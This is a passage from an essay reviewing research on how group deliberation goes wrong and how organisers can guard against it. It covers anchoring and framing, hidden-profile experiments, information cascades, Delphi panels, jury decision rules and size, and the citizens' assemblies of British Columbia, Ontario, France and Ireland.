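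In *Framing and Deliberation*, Druckman and Nelson (2003) tested whether discussion removes framing effects. Participants read an article on campaign finance reform that emphasised either free speech or the influence of special interests, and the emphasis changed their opinions. The effect persisted when people then talked only with others who had read the same version, but disappeared when they talked with people who had read the other version. The effect was also short-lived among people who had no discussion.

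In *Political Preference Formation*, Druckman (2004) obtained similar results with logically equivalent frames. An opposing frame, or discussion among people who had seen different frames, greatly reduced the framing effect and often removed it.

As with a shared anchor, members can correct one another's starting points only if those points differ, so a group with varied opinions can still fail to do so if everyone has read the same briefing. Mixing frames also protects people only from the frames that the organisers thought to include. If both versions of a briefing describe nature as a resource for humans, their readers may never question that assumption when they discuss it.

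### What an organiser can do

Warning people about anchoring is unlikely to be enough to prevent it. According to Read the Sequences, a site that hosts essays on human reasoning, people still anchored after experimenters told them not to. Organisers have more promising options, but researchers have tested them mostly on estimates, prices and penalties. The experiments on anchoring do not show whether a draft list of moral principles would influence a group as strongly as a number does.

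Organisers can ask for **private estimates** before anyone sees a number or proposal. De Wilde and colleagues found that anchors act early, on individual preferences, which is a good reason to do this and not to wait until the briefing is over. However, people may become attached to whatever they wrote first. Imhoff and Nickolaus mention that a wish to be consistent with one's own earlier answer might by itself produce anchoring. None of the studies above tested private estimates as a remedy on a question of value.

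The evidence on **bounded scales** is the most relevant because it concerns punishment, which is partly a moral question. People agreed far more when they rated punishment on a scale than when they set an amount of money. But ratings still polarized in discussion, and the agreement concerned personal injury cases, on which most people share the same intuitions. The ends of a scale can also act as anchors, as a legal cap on damages did in several experiments listed by Bystranowski and colleagues. Some decisions, such as how much of a budget to set aside for future generations, eventually need an amount. A group could first rate how important future generations' claim is and then separately discuss how to convert that rating into an amount, which would at least show where its members disagree.

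A fixed reference point for that conversion would make groups agree more with each other, as a reference tone does when people rate loudness. It would also pull all the groups towards that point, so agreement between groups that started from the same one is weak evidence that their conclusion is sound.

Organisers can also present **opposed starting proposals**. The German sentencing experiment and Druckman's work support this, while the malpractice trial suggests that a modest counter-proposal may do little against an extreme one. *How Multiple Anchors Affect Judgment*, however, reports from laboratory experiments and eBay that when a moderate second number accompanied the first, people relied on the moderate one more if the first was extreme. Druckman's participants discussed politics, which involves values, but they responded to two ready-made frames on one issue. Most moral questions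 have more than two serious positions, and whoever chooses the opposed pair also decides what will look like the middle.

The evidence on varying the order of proposals or speakers is mixed. Imhoff and Nickolaus found no effect of order, whereas *Judgment in the presence of multiple conflicting anchors* reports that the anchor people encountered first had a disproportionate influence. The law students had both demands in a booklet and could turn back to check them, which listeners in a meeting cannot do, so written proposals may be safer than speeches. Rotating the order across many groups would stop one proposal from always having the advantage, but each group would still hear something first. Organisers could also measure the effect of order by comparing the conclusions of groups that heard the proposals in different orders.

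## Running the discussion and taking the decision

Members may keep what they know to themselves even after a fair briefing. Sunstein (2004) writes in *Group Judgments* that some people stay quiet because they assume the others are better informed, and some because they fear disapproval. Even when nobody is deferential or afraid, a group can miss important facts because of how those facts are spread among its members.

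### Facts that only one member knows

Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile, in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Suppose three people must choose between options A and B. Seven points favour A and four favour B, all equally strong, and the three people know the following points:

| | Points known for A | Points known for B | Preference |
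|---|---|---|---|
| Xenia | 1, 2 and 3 | All four | B |
| Yusuf | 1, 4 and 5 | All four | B |
| Zoe | 1, 6 and 7 | All four | B |
| The three together | All seven | All four | A |

Each person knows three points for A and four for B, so all three arrive preferring B. If they shared everything, they would have seven points for A and four for B, and would prefer A. But they already agree, so they have little reason to keep talking.

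The example comes from Stasser and Titus's *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They expected two biases to prevent such groups from finding the best option. The first is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each member of a four-person group has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact known to one has a 30 per cent chance. The second is that people tend to remember and mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

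They tested this on students in groups of four, who chose between three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good qualities and the other two had four each. In some groups, everyone read the full descriptions. In the rest, each student read about only two of A's good qualities, but the four students together had all eight. The experimenters warned everyone that other members might have different information.

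Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83 per cent chose candidate A, compared with only 18 per cent of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion made some of the divided groups worse. Where the descriptions favoured candidate B, private support for B rose from 61 per cent before discussion to 75 per cent afterwards. Students in the divided groups also remembered more of the winner's good qualities after discussion, though most had read about those qualities beforehand.

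Later research confirms how much group decisions depend on pooling information. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups were eight times less likely to choose the best option when its merits were hidden than when everyone had all the facts, as cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. It also found a correlation of 0.56 between how much unique information groups pooled and how well they decided, according to *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021).

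The problem persists in recent experiments. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave three-person groups a hiring task and promised a bonus if all three members picked the best candidate. Only 15 of the 46 unaided groups (32.6 per cent) did so, compared with 56.5 per cent of groups with an AI facilitator. On average, the unaided groups mentioned 1.7 of the six facts about the best candidate that only one member knew.

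These tasks exaggerate how often groups go wrong, because the experimenters choose the facts so that first impressions mislead. In ordinary life, the facts everyone knows will often support the right choice. Stasser and Titus also use "best" narrowly, to mean the option that the group's combined information favours. A moral question may have no best option even in that sense. But people discussing values also have experiences that few others share. If one member of a group has lived through a famine and the rest have only read about hunger, the group will probably spend most of its time on what they have all read.

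### Facts before preferences

Meetings often begin with each person saying which option they favour, and this seems to be a mistake. In *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt gave some participants bogus information about their fellow members' preferences. According to Nicholson and colleagues, 28 per cent of these participants solved the hidden profile, compared with 61 per cent of those told nothing about the others' preferences. Knowing the preferences did harm even when one of the fictitious members favoured the right option.

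The same pattern appeared in face-to-face groups. When members exchanged facts before preferences, 40 per cent of groups succeeded, compared with 7 per cent of groups that started with preferences. People who knew the others' preferences paid less attention to the facts that came up.

Most of those groups failed even when the facts came first. One reason is that people judge new facts by whether they fit their existing preference. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation by Faulmüller and others that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason alone, even if their members exchanged every fact.

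Organisers could try to prevent this by telling someone to disagree, but the results are mixed. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, each member of a three-person group had to argue for a different candidate. Members brought up more of the unshared facts, but their decisions were no better. In another, groups with an appointed devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal friction. Genuine disagreement has worked better, improving both the exchange of facts and the decision. Groups also do better when members know who is informed about what, so an organiser could announce that one member has worked in farming and another in hospitals, without revealing what either thinks.

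### Information cascades

The order in which people announce their views can affect what the group learns. In an information cascade, later speakers sensibly follow earlier ones, and the group never hears what the later speakers knew.

Suppose a jar is equally likely to contain two red balls and one blue or two blue and one red. People take turns to draw a ball, look at it in private, put it back and announce which colour they think is more common. The first two people both draw red and say "red". The third draws blue. She can infer from their guesses that both drew red, which outweighs her one blue, so she also says "red". The fourth person learns nothing from her guess, because she would have said "red" whatever she drew. He and everyone after him are in the same position as she was and also say "red", so fifty people could agree on the basis of two draws.

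A group like this will often be wrong. There is a one in nine chance that the first two draws both mislead, and a four in nine chance that both are right. If the two draws differ, and people with evenly balanced evidence trust their own draw, the process in effect starts again. A long line of people therefore settles on the wrong answer one time in five. If 25 people instead wrote down their draws and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 4 per cent of the time.

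When Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran a version of this game with students in 1997, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier draws made one possible. In a real discussion, unlike in the game, people can explain why they hold a view. If the third speaker says "I drew blue, but I'm going along with the first two", the fourth knows not to count that agreement as further evidence. A chair can therefore weaken a cascade by asking for reasons, but may start one by going round the table collecting only positions.

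### Private judgments and anonymous rounds

Organisers can prevent a cascade by collecting everyone's private judgment before anyone speaks. Early answers then cannot influence later ones, and the group has a record of how much members disagreed at the start. But private judgments do not solve a hidden profile. All the students in Stasser and Titus's experiment recorded a private preference before they talked, and most groups with divided information still chose badly. The experiments on preferences suggest that organisers should collect the judgments early but keep them sealed until the group has discussed the facts.

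The **Delphi method**, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, takes this further by keeping the whole exchange anonymous. Each panel member, usually an expert, answers a questionnaire alone. A coordinator summarises the answers, often with the median, the spread and some of the reasons people gave, and sends the summary to everyone. The members then revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers settle or the planned rounds are over.

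Members of a Delphi panel can't defer to a famous colleague or a confident speaker, because they don't know who said what. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi panels were more accurate than the plain average of individual judgments in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi panels were more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties.

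These studies mostly concerned forecasts and factual estimates, where researchers could check the answers. Anonymity also doesn't remove all pressure, because members still see where the majority stands. If the coordinator reports only a median, members may move towards it without hearing any reasons. For a question of values, it would be safer to circulate the reasons first and the numbers later, or to leave the numbers out. The coordinator who writes the summaries has much the same power as the author of a briefing.

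### Averaging across small groups

Averaging private answers works well for estimates because independent errors tend to cancel out. In one experiment that Sunstein describes, 56 students guessed how many beans were in a jar that held 850. Their average was 871, which was closer than all but one of the individual guesses.

Discussion threatens that independence, but it can still help if the crowd talks in many separate groups. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people at a live event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to half the questions. Afterward, everyone answered alone again.

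In the 280 groups with complete data, the average of four group answers had an error 49 per cent smaller than the average of all 1,400 first answers. Having a second chance to think explains little of this. On the questions people had not discussed, averaging their second answers reduced the error by less than 3 per cent compared with averaging their first.

Discussion made answers more alike within groups but increased the differences between groups. Averaging revised answers from people in different groups produced an error 26 per cent smaller than averaging the same number of answers from fewer groups. The groups' remaining errors differed and partly cancelled out.

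The groups seem to have done more than average their guesses. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, repeated the experiment in 125 online groups of four and read the conversations. Some groups compared their first guesses and combined them. Others broke the problem into parts, for instance by estimating the Eiffel Tower's height as 100 storeys of 3.5 metres each. The groups that broke the problem down made smaller errors, though both kinds of group had started out equally accurate. In a further experiment with 60 groups, those told to break the problem down were more accurate than those told to combine their guesses.

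This is good evidence that discussion can improve factual estimates, which a long reflection would also need. But averaging is much less useful for moral questions. If half of the groups conclude that animals have rights and the other half conclude that they do not, the midpoint is not obviously closer to the truth. For such questions, the growing differences between groups matter more. Organisers who run many separate groups can at least see these differences, while one large assembly would produce a single answer without showing how easily it could have reached a different one.

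*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* points out that combining private votes can also lead to the wrong choice when the information is divided among the voters. Xenia, Yusuf and Zoe would all vote for B, so no method of adding up their votes could reveal that their combined facts favour A.

### The first ballot in the jury room

Juries have to turn their members' views into one decision. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel used interviews with jurors to reconstruct the first ballots of 225 criminal juries in Chicago and Brooklyn. The side with a majority on the first ballot won about nine times in ten. Kalven and Zeisel compared deliberation to developing a photograph, because the picture is already on the film.

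Stasser and Titus's students behaved in much the same way. In 47 of their groups, one candidate began with more supporters than any other, and 43 of these groups chose that candidate. Seven groups chose candidate A even though information was divided among their members, and all seven had at least two members who had favoured A from the start.

Even if the first ballot seems to predict a jury's verdict, deliberation may still have an effect. When the evidence is strong, jurors will mostly vote the same way at first and should still do so at the end. Marla Sandys and Ronald Dillehay also found in 1995 that juries in Kentucky usually talked about the case before they voted, so some of the persuasion may have come before the first ballot.

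The majority's advantage also depends on which side it favours. In a 2001 review of 45 years of research on jury deliberation, Dennis Devine and colleagues concluded that a twelve-member jury will probably convict if ten or more members favour conviction at first, and will probably acquit if seven or fewer do. With eight or nine, the result is close to a toss-up. Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr showed in 1988 that jurors who favour acquittal tend to have more influence than an equal number who favour conviction. They traced this to the rule that jurors must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, which makes acquittal easier to defend. Any long deliberation with a burden of proof, such as a presumption against irreversible steps, would probably give one side a similar advantage. That may be desirable, but the organisers should choose it deliberately.

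### How majorities grow without persuasion

When groups follow their majorities, an option can look more popular than it is. Suppose 60 per cent of a population favour an option, and organisers randomly divide people into groups of five. If each group adopts the view most of its members already hold, it chooses the option when it contains three, four or five supporters. The probabilities are about 34.6, 25.9 and 7.8 per cent, so a group has about a 68 per cent chance of choosing the option. Larger groups increase this chance further.

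| Members in each group | Groups that choose the option |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |

Nobody in this example has changed their mind or even needed to speak. If the organisers announced that deliberation had raised support from 60 to 68 per cent, they would be comparing the opinions of individuals with the decisions of groups. Private surveys would show 60 per cent both before and after deliberation. Deliberative polls avoid this mistake because their groups make no collective decision.

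A change of mind needs a further check, because people can also change their views to match the group. In Stasser and Titus's fully informed groups, all the students had read the same complete descriptions, so discussion could not give them new facts. Private support for candidate A still rose from 67 to 85 per cent. Some students may have been reminded of points they had overlooked, and others may have been reassured by the majority.

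The effect could become very large if a process repeats. Suppose that after each round everyone sincerely adopts their group's choice, and the organisers then reshuffle people into new groups of five. Support would rise from 60 to 68 per cent in the first round, 81 per cent in the second and 95 per cent in the third, even though nobody had offered an argument. Real people change their views less readily than this, but near-unanimity after many rounds is still weak evidence that one side had the better case. Private surveys would not reveal the problem, because people would honestly report their new views.

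### Decision rules and early votes

The decision rule determines how many people a majority has to convince. In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed a filmed murder trial to 69 mock juries of twelve, made up of people called for jury service in Massachusetts. Some juries had to reach a unanimous verdict, while others needed only ten or eight of the twelve votes.

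The three rules led to broadly similar verdicts but very different discussions. Juries that had to be unanimous deliberated for more than two hours on average, compared with about an hour and a quarter for juries that needed eight votes. Under the majority rules, members of small factions spoke less, and juries tended to stop soon after they had enough votes. Juries that had to be unanimous kept talking after eight members had agreed, and some then corrected mistakes about the evidence or asked the judge to explain the law.

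Hastie and colleagues also distinguished two styles of deliberation. Verdict-driven juries voted early, and jurors then argued for the verdict they had chosen. Evidence-driven juries went through the evidence first, tried to agree on what had happened, and voted late. The evidence-driven juries discussed the evidence more thoroughly and tied it more closely to the law.

The juries chose their own style, however, so a thoughtful jury may have been more likely both to delay its vote and to deliberate well. In the hidden-profile experiments, the researchers assigned the order of discussion, and groups that heard preferences first did much worse. This suggests that early voting causes some of the difference. Organisers can easily postpone the first vote, and the two kinds of evidence together are a good reason to do so.

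### Six members or twelve

American courts have allowed juries of six in many cases since 1970, when the Supreme Court saw little difference between six jurors and twelve. Michael Saks and Mollie Marti tested that assumption in 1997 with a meta-analysis of 17 studies covering about 2,061 juries. Twelve-person juries were more likely than six-person juries to include members of minority groups. They also deliberated longer, failed to reach a verdict more often and possibly remembered the testimony better.

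Larger juries are more likely to include people who hold a minority view, mostly as a matter of arithmetic. If one person in ten holds the view, a random jury of twelve has a 72 per cent chance of including at least one of them, compared with 47 per cent for a jury of six. The chance of including at least two is 34 per cent for a jury of twelve and 11 per cent for a jury of six.

A second dissenter may matter more than the first. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often agreed with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, but they did so much less when one other person broke with the group. This fits Stasser and Titus's finding that only groups with two early supporters of the best candidate overcame the division of information among their members. Random selection alone will often leave a dissenter isolated in a small group. Organisers who know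 people's initial views could put two people who share a rare view in the same group, though other groups would then have nobody who held it.

But larger groups give each person less time to speak, and if they simply follow the majority, they magnify a small lead more than a group of five would, as the table above shows. Several small groups that report separately may preserve more of the disagreement than one large group, provided nobody reduces each report to a single vote.

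### Who speaks

Even when a group includes people with different views, some of them may say little. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker studied this in 2012 in groups of five that discussed how to distribute income. They varied the number of women in each group and whether the group decided by majority or unanimous vote, and measured how long each person spoke.

Women generally spoke less than men, but the gap depended on how the decision rule combined with the number of women in the group. In Myers and Mendelberg's summary, women were much less disadvantaged when they were a large majority in a group that decided by majority, or when they were few in a group that decided unanimously. This is probably because four men can ignore one woman and still decide under majority rule, but under unanimity they need her agreement and so have a reason to listen. When women are the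 majority, majority rule gives them the power to decide.

No single decision rule therefore produces equal participation in every group. An organiser who knows that a minority will be small can protect it by requiring unanimity, or can use majority rule and make sure that people who usually speak less are in the majority. The experiment looked only at gender and one discussion subject in the United States, so the pattern may not hold for differences in class, education or language.

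Equal speaking time is also only part of what matters. Myers and Mendelberg mention testing whether information has the same influence whoever introduces it. A group could give everyone ten minutes and still ignore a good point until a more respected member repeats it. To detect this, researchers could give the same fact to different members in different groups and record how often each group uses it.

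### The case for and against unanimity

A unanimity rule gives the majority a reason to listen to every dissenter, and in the jury experiments it led to longer and more careful discussion. Recordings of 50 real civil juries in Arizona, where six of eight jurors could decide the case, offer some support. Shari Diamond, Mary Rose and Beth Murphy found that jurors knew they did not need everyone to agree and sometimes used this as a reason to stop engaging with those who disagreed.

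The same rule gives the majority a reason to pressure the dissenter. Only about one jury in twenty failed to agree in the trials that Kalven and Zeisel studied, so nearly all jurors who began in a minority either won the others over or gave in. The verdicts don't show how many jurors were persuaded and how many gave in because they wanted to go home. The Colorado groups were also told to seek consensus, and their views became more alike and more extreme. Nicholson and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups with a norm of critical thinking did better on a hidden profile task than groups with a norm of consensus.

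Unanimity can also protect a bad status quo. If a society that permits slavery can abolish it only by unanimous agreement, one slaveholder can block the change. The rule is more attractive for irreversible decisions, such as committing distant resources to one vision of the good, because a failure to agree leaves the choice open. Even then, a small group could use its veto to bargain for something unrelated.

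Much of the benefit of unanimity seems to come from having to listen, which organisers can require directly. They could allow a vote only after the group has restated each minority position in terms its holders accept, then decide by a large majority and publish the dissenters' reasons. No study described here has tested this combination. A group that decides unanimously should then hold a secret ballot on what each member would have chosen alone. If a fifth of them still prefer another option, the organisers will know that the agreement was partly due to the unanimity rule.

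## Keeping a process on course over months, and what lasts afterwards

A weekend of deliberation is too short for participants to form close friendships, come to depend on a teacher or lose touch with how outsiders see the subject, but members of a citizens' assembly may meet for most of a year. The best-documented long cases are three assemblies on electoral reform, held in British Columbia in 2004, the Netherlands in 2006 and Ontario in 2006–07. Patrick Fournier and four colleagues surveyed the members repeatedly during the assemblies and compared the three cases in *When Citizens Decide* (2011).

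### British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands

British Columbia used the first-past-the-post system, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins. In 1996 the party that came second in the popular vote won most of the seats, and in 2001 the Liberals won 77 of 79 seats with 58 per cent of the vote. The Liberal government then asked 160 citizens, chosen by lottery, whether the province should change its voting system.

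The members began with almost no knowledge of electoral systems. From January to March they heard lectures and talked in small groups, and finished by naming the values that mattered most to them: local representation, a fair match between votes and seats, and choice for voters. They had not yet picked a system when they held 50 public hearings, where most speakers wanted a mixed-member proportional system. This system keeps single-member districts but adds seats from party lists to bring each party's total closer to its share of the vote. Lang (2007), in *But is it For Real?*, notes that several expert panels had recommended the same system for Canada.

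In the autumn the members instead chose the single transferable vote (STV), under which voters rank candidates in districts that elect several representatives. The vote was 123 for STV and 31 for a mixed system, according to FairVote's campaign page *BC-STV*. Few members had heard of STV at the start (Blais, Carty and Fournier, 2009, *Do citizens' assemblies make reasoned choices?*). Most therefore had no opinion of it that discussion could exaggerate, so this was not group polarization of the kind seen in Colorado. Before-and-after surveys are of little help in measuring drift when people start with no view of the option they eventually choose.

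Ontario's assembly followed the same format and recommended a mixed-member system. The Dutch assembly decided early to keep the country's proportional system and suggest changes to it. Fournier and colleagues attribute the difference between the two Canadian results to the members' values, since the two groups prioritized different objectives.

In *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies*, a review of the book and an earlier collection, Richard French (2012) doubts that this is enough. If an assembly speaks for what the whole public would think after learning and deliberating, any other representative group from British Columbia should also have chosen STV, and any other from Ontario a mixed system. French asks whether that is plausible. Each province held only one assembly, so we don't know whether a second would have made the same choice.

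### Whether the staff steered the result

Politicians seem to have interfered very little in British Columbia. Lang, who attended all but one of the weekend meetings, reports that the premier told his party's legislators to stay away, and that none came to the learning or deliberation weekends after the opening ceremony. The staff had far more opportunity to influence members. The chair, Jack Blaney, avoided formal rules of order, so it was up to him to judge what counted as consensus. But most of the members Lang interviewed were comfortable with his decisions. Two political scientists, Kenneth Carty and Campbell Sharman, wrote and taught the curriculum.

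On the first day, Carty gave a lecture called "Our Adversarial Political System", which contrasted first-past-the-post, where choices are reduced to for or against, with "consensual" systems that represent many opinions. An observer who sat in on a discussion group later that day found its members sympathetic to less adversarial politics. They may already have felt that way because of the province's recent elections, but few people would volunteer to defend a system described as adversarial. The same observer later concluded that, because staff helped identify "core values" so early, members may not have assessed the options fully independently.

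*When Citizens Decide* tested for steering and found no perceptible bias in how the staff presented the options, and members did not feel that the staff had steered them. But French also quotes the book's admission that it is "hard to believe that the experts had no influence at all", since the members knew so little when they started.

The members' impressions are weak evidence, because a person who has learned a subject from only one teacher has no other version to compare it with. Carty also co-wrote the book, as did Jonathan Rose, who taught the members in Ontario. French does not question their good faith, but he regrets that the book included no research on the academic directors. He worries that they unintentionally brought their own intellectual commitments to the job.

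The choice of STV is some evidence that the members were not steered. Carty (2005) said in *Turning Voters into Citizens*, a lecture given before the referendum, that many people had expected another mixed-member proposal. The members evidently did not defer to expert opinion in general, though this tells us less about how they responded to their own teachers. But all three assemblies favoured some form of proportional representation. Either the arguments for it are strong or the political scientists who teach such courses tend to think they are, and we cannot tell which from three assemblies with similar teachers.

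A few confident or well-informed members could also have led the others. The vote was 123 to 31, so a small faction can't have won on its own numbers, but it could have persuaded or intimidated others. The organisers did change the membership of the small groups from time to time, which would have kept any one person from dominating the same dozen people all year.

### Experts and lawyers at the French climate convention

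The organisers of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate gave outsiders a more open role in writing the proposals. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 citizens met for seven weekends to find ways to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Macron had promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation. The proposals therefore had to be precise enough to become law. A committee of lawyers helped to draft them, and technical experts advised on what would work.

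A governance committee planned the sessions and chose many of the speakers. The organisers assigned members by lot to five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. Each member came to know one subject well and had to rely on colleagues for the other four. At the end, everyone voted on the measures in thematic blocks. The convention adopted 149 proposals, mostly by very large majorities, and rejected only a cut in the working week to 28 hours. These majorities may show real agreement, but members who had spent months on housing were poorly placed to challenge the transport group. Voting on a whole block also hides doubts about individual measures.

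Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and a large team of researchers observed the convention and published their assessment in 2022. They judged that the committees' input was significant but had not taken away the citizens' freedom of choice or creativity. They found that the process built consensus among the members but won little support from the wider public.

Critics saw less independence. One of the committee's co-chairs, Laurence Tubiana, headed the European Climate Foundation, and the other, Thierry Pech, ran a centre-left think tank, so a sceptic of strong climate policy had reason to doubt that the programme was neutral. The members' refusal to cut working hours shows that they could turn a proposal down, but not what they would have proposed with other experts. A lawyer who rewrites a vague idea as a workable rule has to decide what the idea meant, and the members may accept the new version because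 it sounds more professional. Organisers could reveal changes in meaning by publishing the members' wording beside the lawyers' and asking the members in a secret vote whether the two versions mean the same thing.

### Members who leave and members who rotate

Running a process over months creates problems even when the staff are scrupulous. The most obvious is that members leave, which Sunstein warned can shift a group's average by itself. If an evenly split assembly of 100 loses ten members from one side, the other side's share rises from 50 to 56 per cent.

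British Columbia largely avoided this. *An Assessment of the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform* (Redekop, 2005) reports that eight people withdrew and were replaced, and that one later resignation left a seat empty. The assembly paid members $150 for each meeting day and covered their travel, hotels, meals and child care. Its members were also unusually likely to stay. Lang found that many described themselves as people who finish what they start, and that even those with little schooling said they had joined because they liked to learn.

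Much of the selection had therefore happened before the first meeting. Only about 7.5 per cent of the people invited expressed interest. Those who took part were more educated than the average resident and more active in churches and community groups, and 11 per cent belonged to visible minorities, compared with 22 per cent of the province's population. A process can keep nearly all its members because the people who would have left never joined, so a low dropout rate does not by itself show that the process still represents the public.

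A standing body can deliberately rotate its members. In 2019 the parliament of East Belgium, a small German-speaking region, set up a permanent citizens' council of 24 people. They serve for 18 months, and a third of them change every six months. The council chooses topics, and a separate assembly, drawn by lot for each topic, writes the recommendations. The short terms keep members from becoming professionals, but they also make new members depend more on the permanent staff, who remember what happened before.

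Rotating members does not necessarily remove drift, because newcomers learn from those already there. In 1961 Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell asked small groups in a dark room to estimate how far a point of light had moved. The light was still, but people in this situation usually see some movement. The researchers planted confederates who gave very large estimates, then replaced the group's members one at a time. Inflated estimates persisted for four or five replacements after the last confederate had left, and then faded.

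The participants in that experiment had little reason to defend the inflated figure. Members of an assembly may have more, because they can inherit arguments and documents along with a conclusion and become friends with the people who hold it. Replacing a third of the members at a time provides continuity, but it may also preserve an error. Organisers could check for this by occasionally giving the same question to a new group that has no contact with the old one.

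### Growing apart from the public

Members of the Canadian assemblies came to know far more about voting systems than the people they represented, and were aware of the gap. In British Columbia, fewer than a third found the public hearings "very informative", and some complained that speakers could not explain the systems they were recommending. Ontario's members ranked the hearings second from last among the things that had contributed to their assembly's success, above only conversations with family, friends and neighbours. French compares their attitude to that of politicians and officials listening to the public testify.

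Deliberation is meant to produce some of this distance. A member who has studied electoral systems for months should sometimes disagree with a neighbour who has not. But assembly members also form a group with its own identity. Lang describes how the British Columbia staff treated members as VIPs from the start and told them their work was historic. This encouraged people who had never felt entitled to a say in politics, and it probably also gave them a reason to value the group's conclusions.

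*Losers' Consent in a Deliberative Assembly* (Blais, Daoust and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Fournier and colleagues that over 80 per cent of members on the losing side of the votes were satisfied with the decision. Members of those assemblies had grown strongly attached to them, so this satisfaction might reflect loyalty more than a fair process.

Blais and colleagues ran a weekend assembly in Longueuil, a suburb of Montreal, in 2023 to see whether a short meeting would produce the same acceptance. About 100 residents voted on four changes to local elections. How often people lost was unrelated to their satisfaction with how the assembly was run, and even among the seven who lost three of the four votes, four were very satisfied. Losers can therefore accept a process without months of friendship. However, the subjects were uncontroversial, the votes were not binding, and the survey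 covered how the assembly was run, not what it decided. High satisfaction helps a process that needs its members to stay, but a group that has drifted together could report it too.

Referendums show how far the public supported the assemblies' proposals. In 2005, 57 per cent of British Columbia's voters supported STV, just short of the 60 per cent the government required. Support fell to 39 per cent in a second vote in 2009. Ontario's proposal won 37 per cent in 2007. Fournier and colleagues attribute the defeats to a lack of information, because voters who knew more about the assembly or the reform were more favourable. French replies that people who already disliked the old system may have been more likely to inform themselves. British Columbia's proposal also lost 18 points in four years although it rested on the same deliberation, which suggests that referendum results depend on much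 besides the quality of an assembly's reasoning.

*The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum* mentions the suggestion that the earlier assemblies achieved little partly because of a disconnect between their members and wider politics. Ireland tried to reduce that disconnect by including politicians in its Constitutional Convention of 2012–14, which had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. The convention's views still differed from the public's. In 2013, 79 per cent of its members backed same-sex marriage, compared with 62 per cent of voters in a 2015 referendum. On the same day, 73 per cent of voters rejected a lower minimum age for presidents, which the convention had narrowly supported. Including politicians may have helped the convention's proposals reach a vote, but politicians might also sway the citizen members.

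Organisers can partly test whether members' views have moved away from the public's for good reasons. Late in the process, they could recruit a new random sample, explain the members' reasons and the strongest objections to them, and ask for opinions in private. If the newcomers are not persuaded, the members' agreement may depend on something that happened within their group.

### How early choices limit later ones

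Every assembly starts with an agenda that others have set. British Columbia's could consider only how votes turn into seats, so it could not propose, for instance, weaker party discipline in the legislature. In Ontario, a committee of legislators had recommended principles for assessing electoral systems before the assembly existed, and the assembly's members based their analysis on them. Lang argues that members in British Columbia nonetheless reframed the issue and developed new criteria from their experience as voters. Members may therefore be able to think originally within their mandate, but they cannot easily discover what lies outside it.

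The order of decisions can matter even when all the options are on the table and nobody changes their mind. Suppose nine members have to choose between X, Y and Z:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | X | Y | Z |
| Three | Y | Z | X |
| Three | Z | X | Y |

Suppose an assembly prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by six votes to three. If it first votes between X and Y, X survives and then loses to Z. If it starts with Y and Z, X wins, and if it starts with X and Z, Y wins. Whoever schedules the first vote can therefore decide the result. An option that beats every rival directly will win in any order. STV seems to have been such an option in British Columbia, where members preferred it by wide margins to both a mixed system and the existing one. Organisers can check for cycles by asking members to rank all the options in private before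 eliminating any.

Options also disappear without a vote. In *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2025) looked for such losses in a three-day assembly of 19 MIT undergraduates on campus sustainability. Everyone wore a microphone, and the researchers used a language model to find 488 suggestions in the transcripts. The students drafted 29 recommendations and passed 16, each with at least 80 per cent support.

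The researchers then examined the 100 suggestions whose meaning was furthest from any recommendation. They judged 13 to be workable, distinct ideas that the assembly had overlooked, though they did this by hand and others might count differently. The rest mostly expressed general priorities or overlapped with existing recommendations, which the researchers take as a sign of healthy deliberation. Even so, an idea that nobody wrote down on the second day had little chance on the third, when students were mainly revising drafts.

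The transcripts also show how hard it is to tell when someone changed their mind. One student voted on the second day to divest the university's endowment from fossil fuels, then moved to neutral on the third, after experts had raised concerns about feasibility and the proposal had gained a five-year deadline. Poole-Dayan and colleagues present this as a change of opinion. But in an earlier discussion the student had already said that abrupt divestment would not be worth the loss of funding for research and poorer students, so the second vote may have expressed a doubt the student had from the start. This possibility would not be visible from the votes alone, though transcripts record only what people chose to say aloud.

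People Powered's *Citizens' assemblies* suggests giving participants time to discuss their mandate before they meet any experts, because experts immediately "create frameworks around their thinking". This takes little effort and leaves a record of early ideas that organisers can compare with the final list. Reopening the agenda at fixed points would also help, because participants could restore options they had dropped before they understood them.

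### What remained after America in One Room

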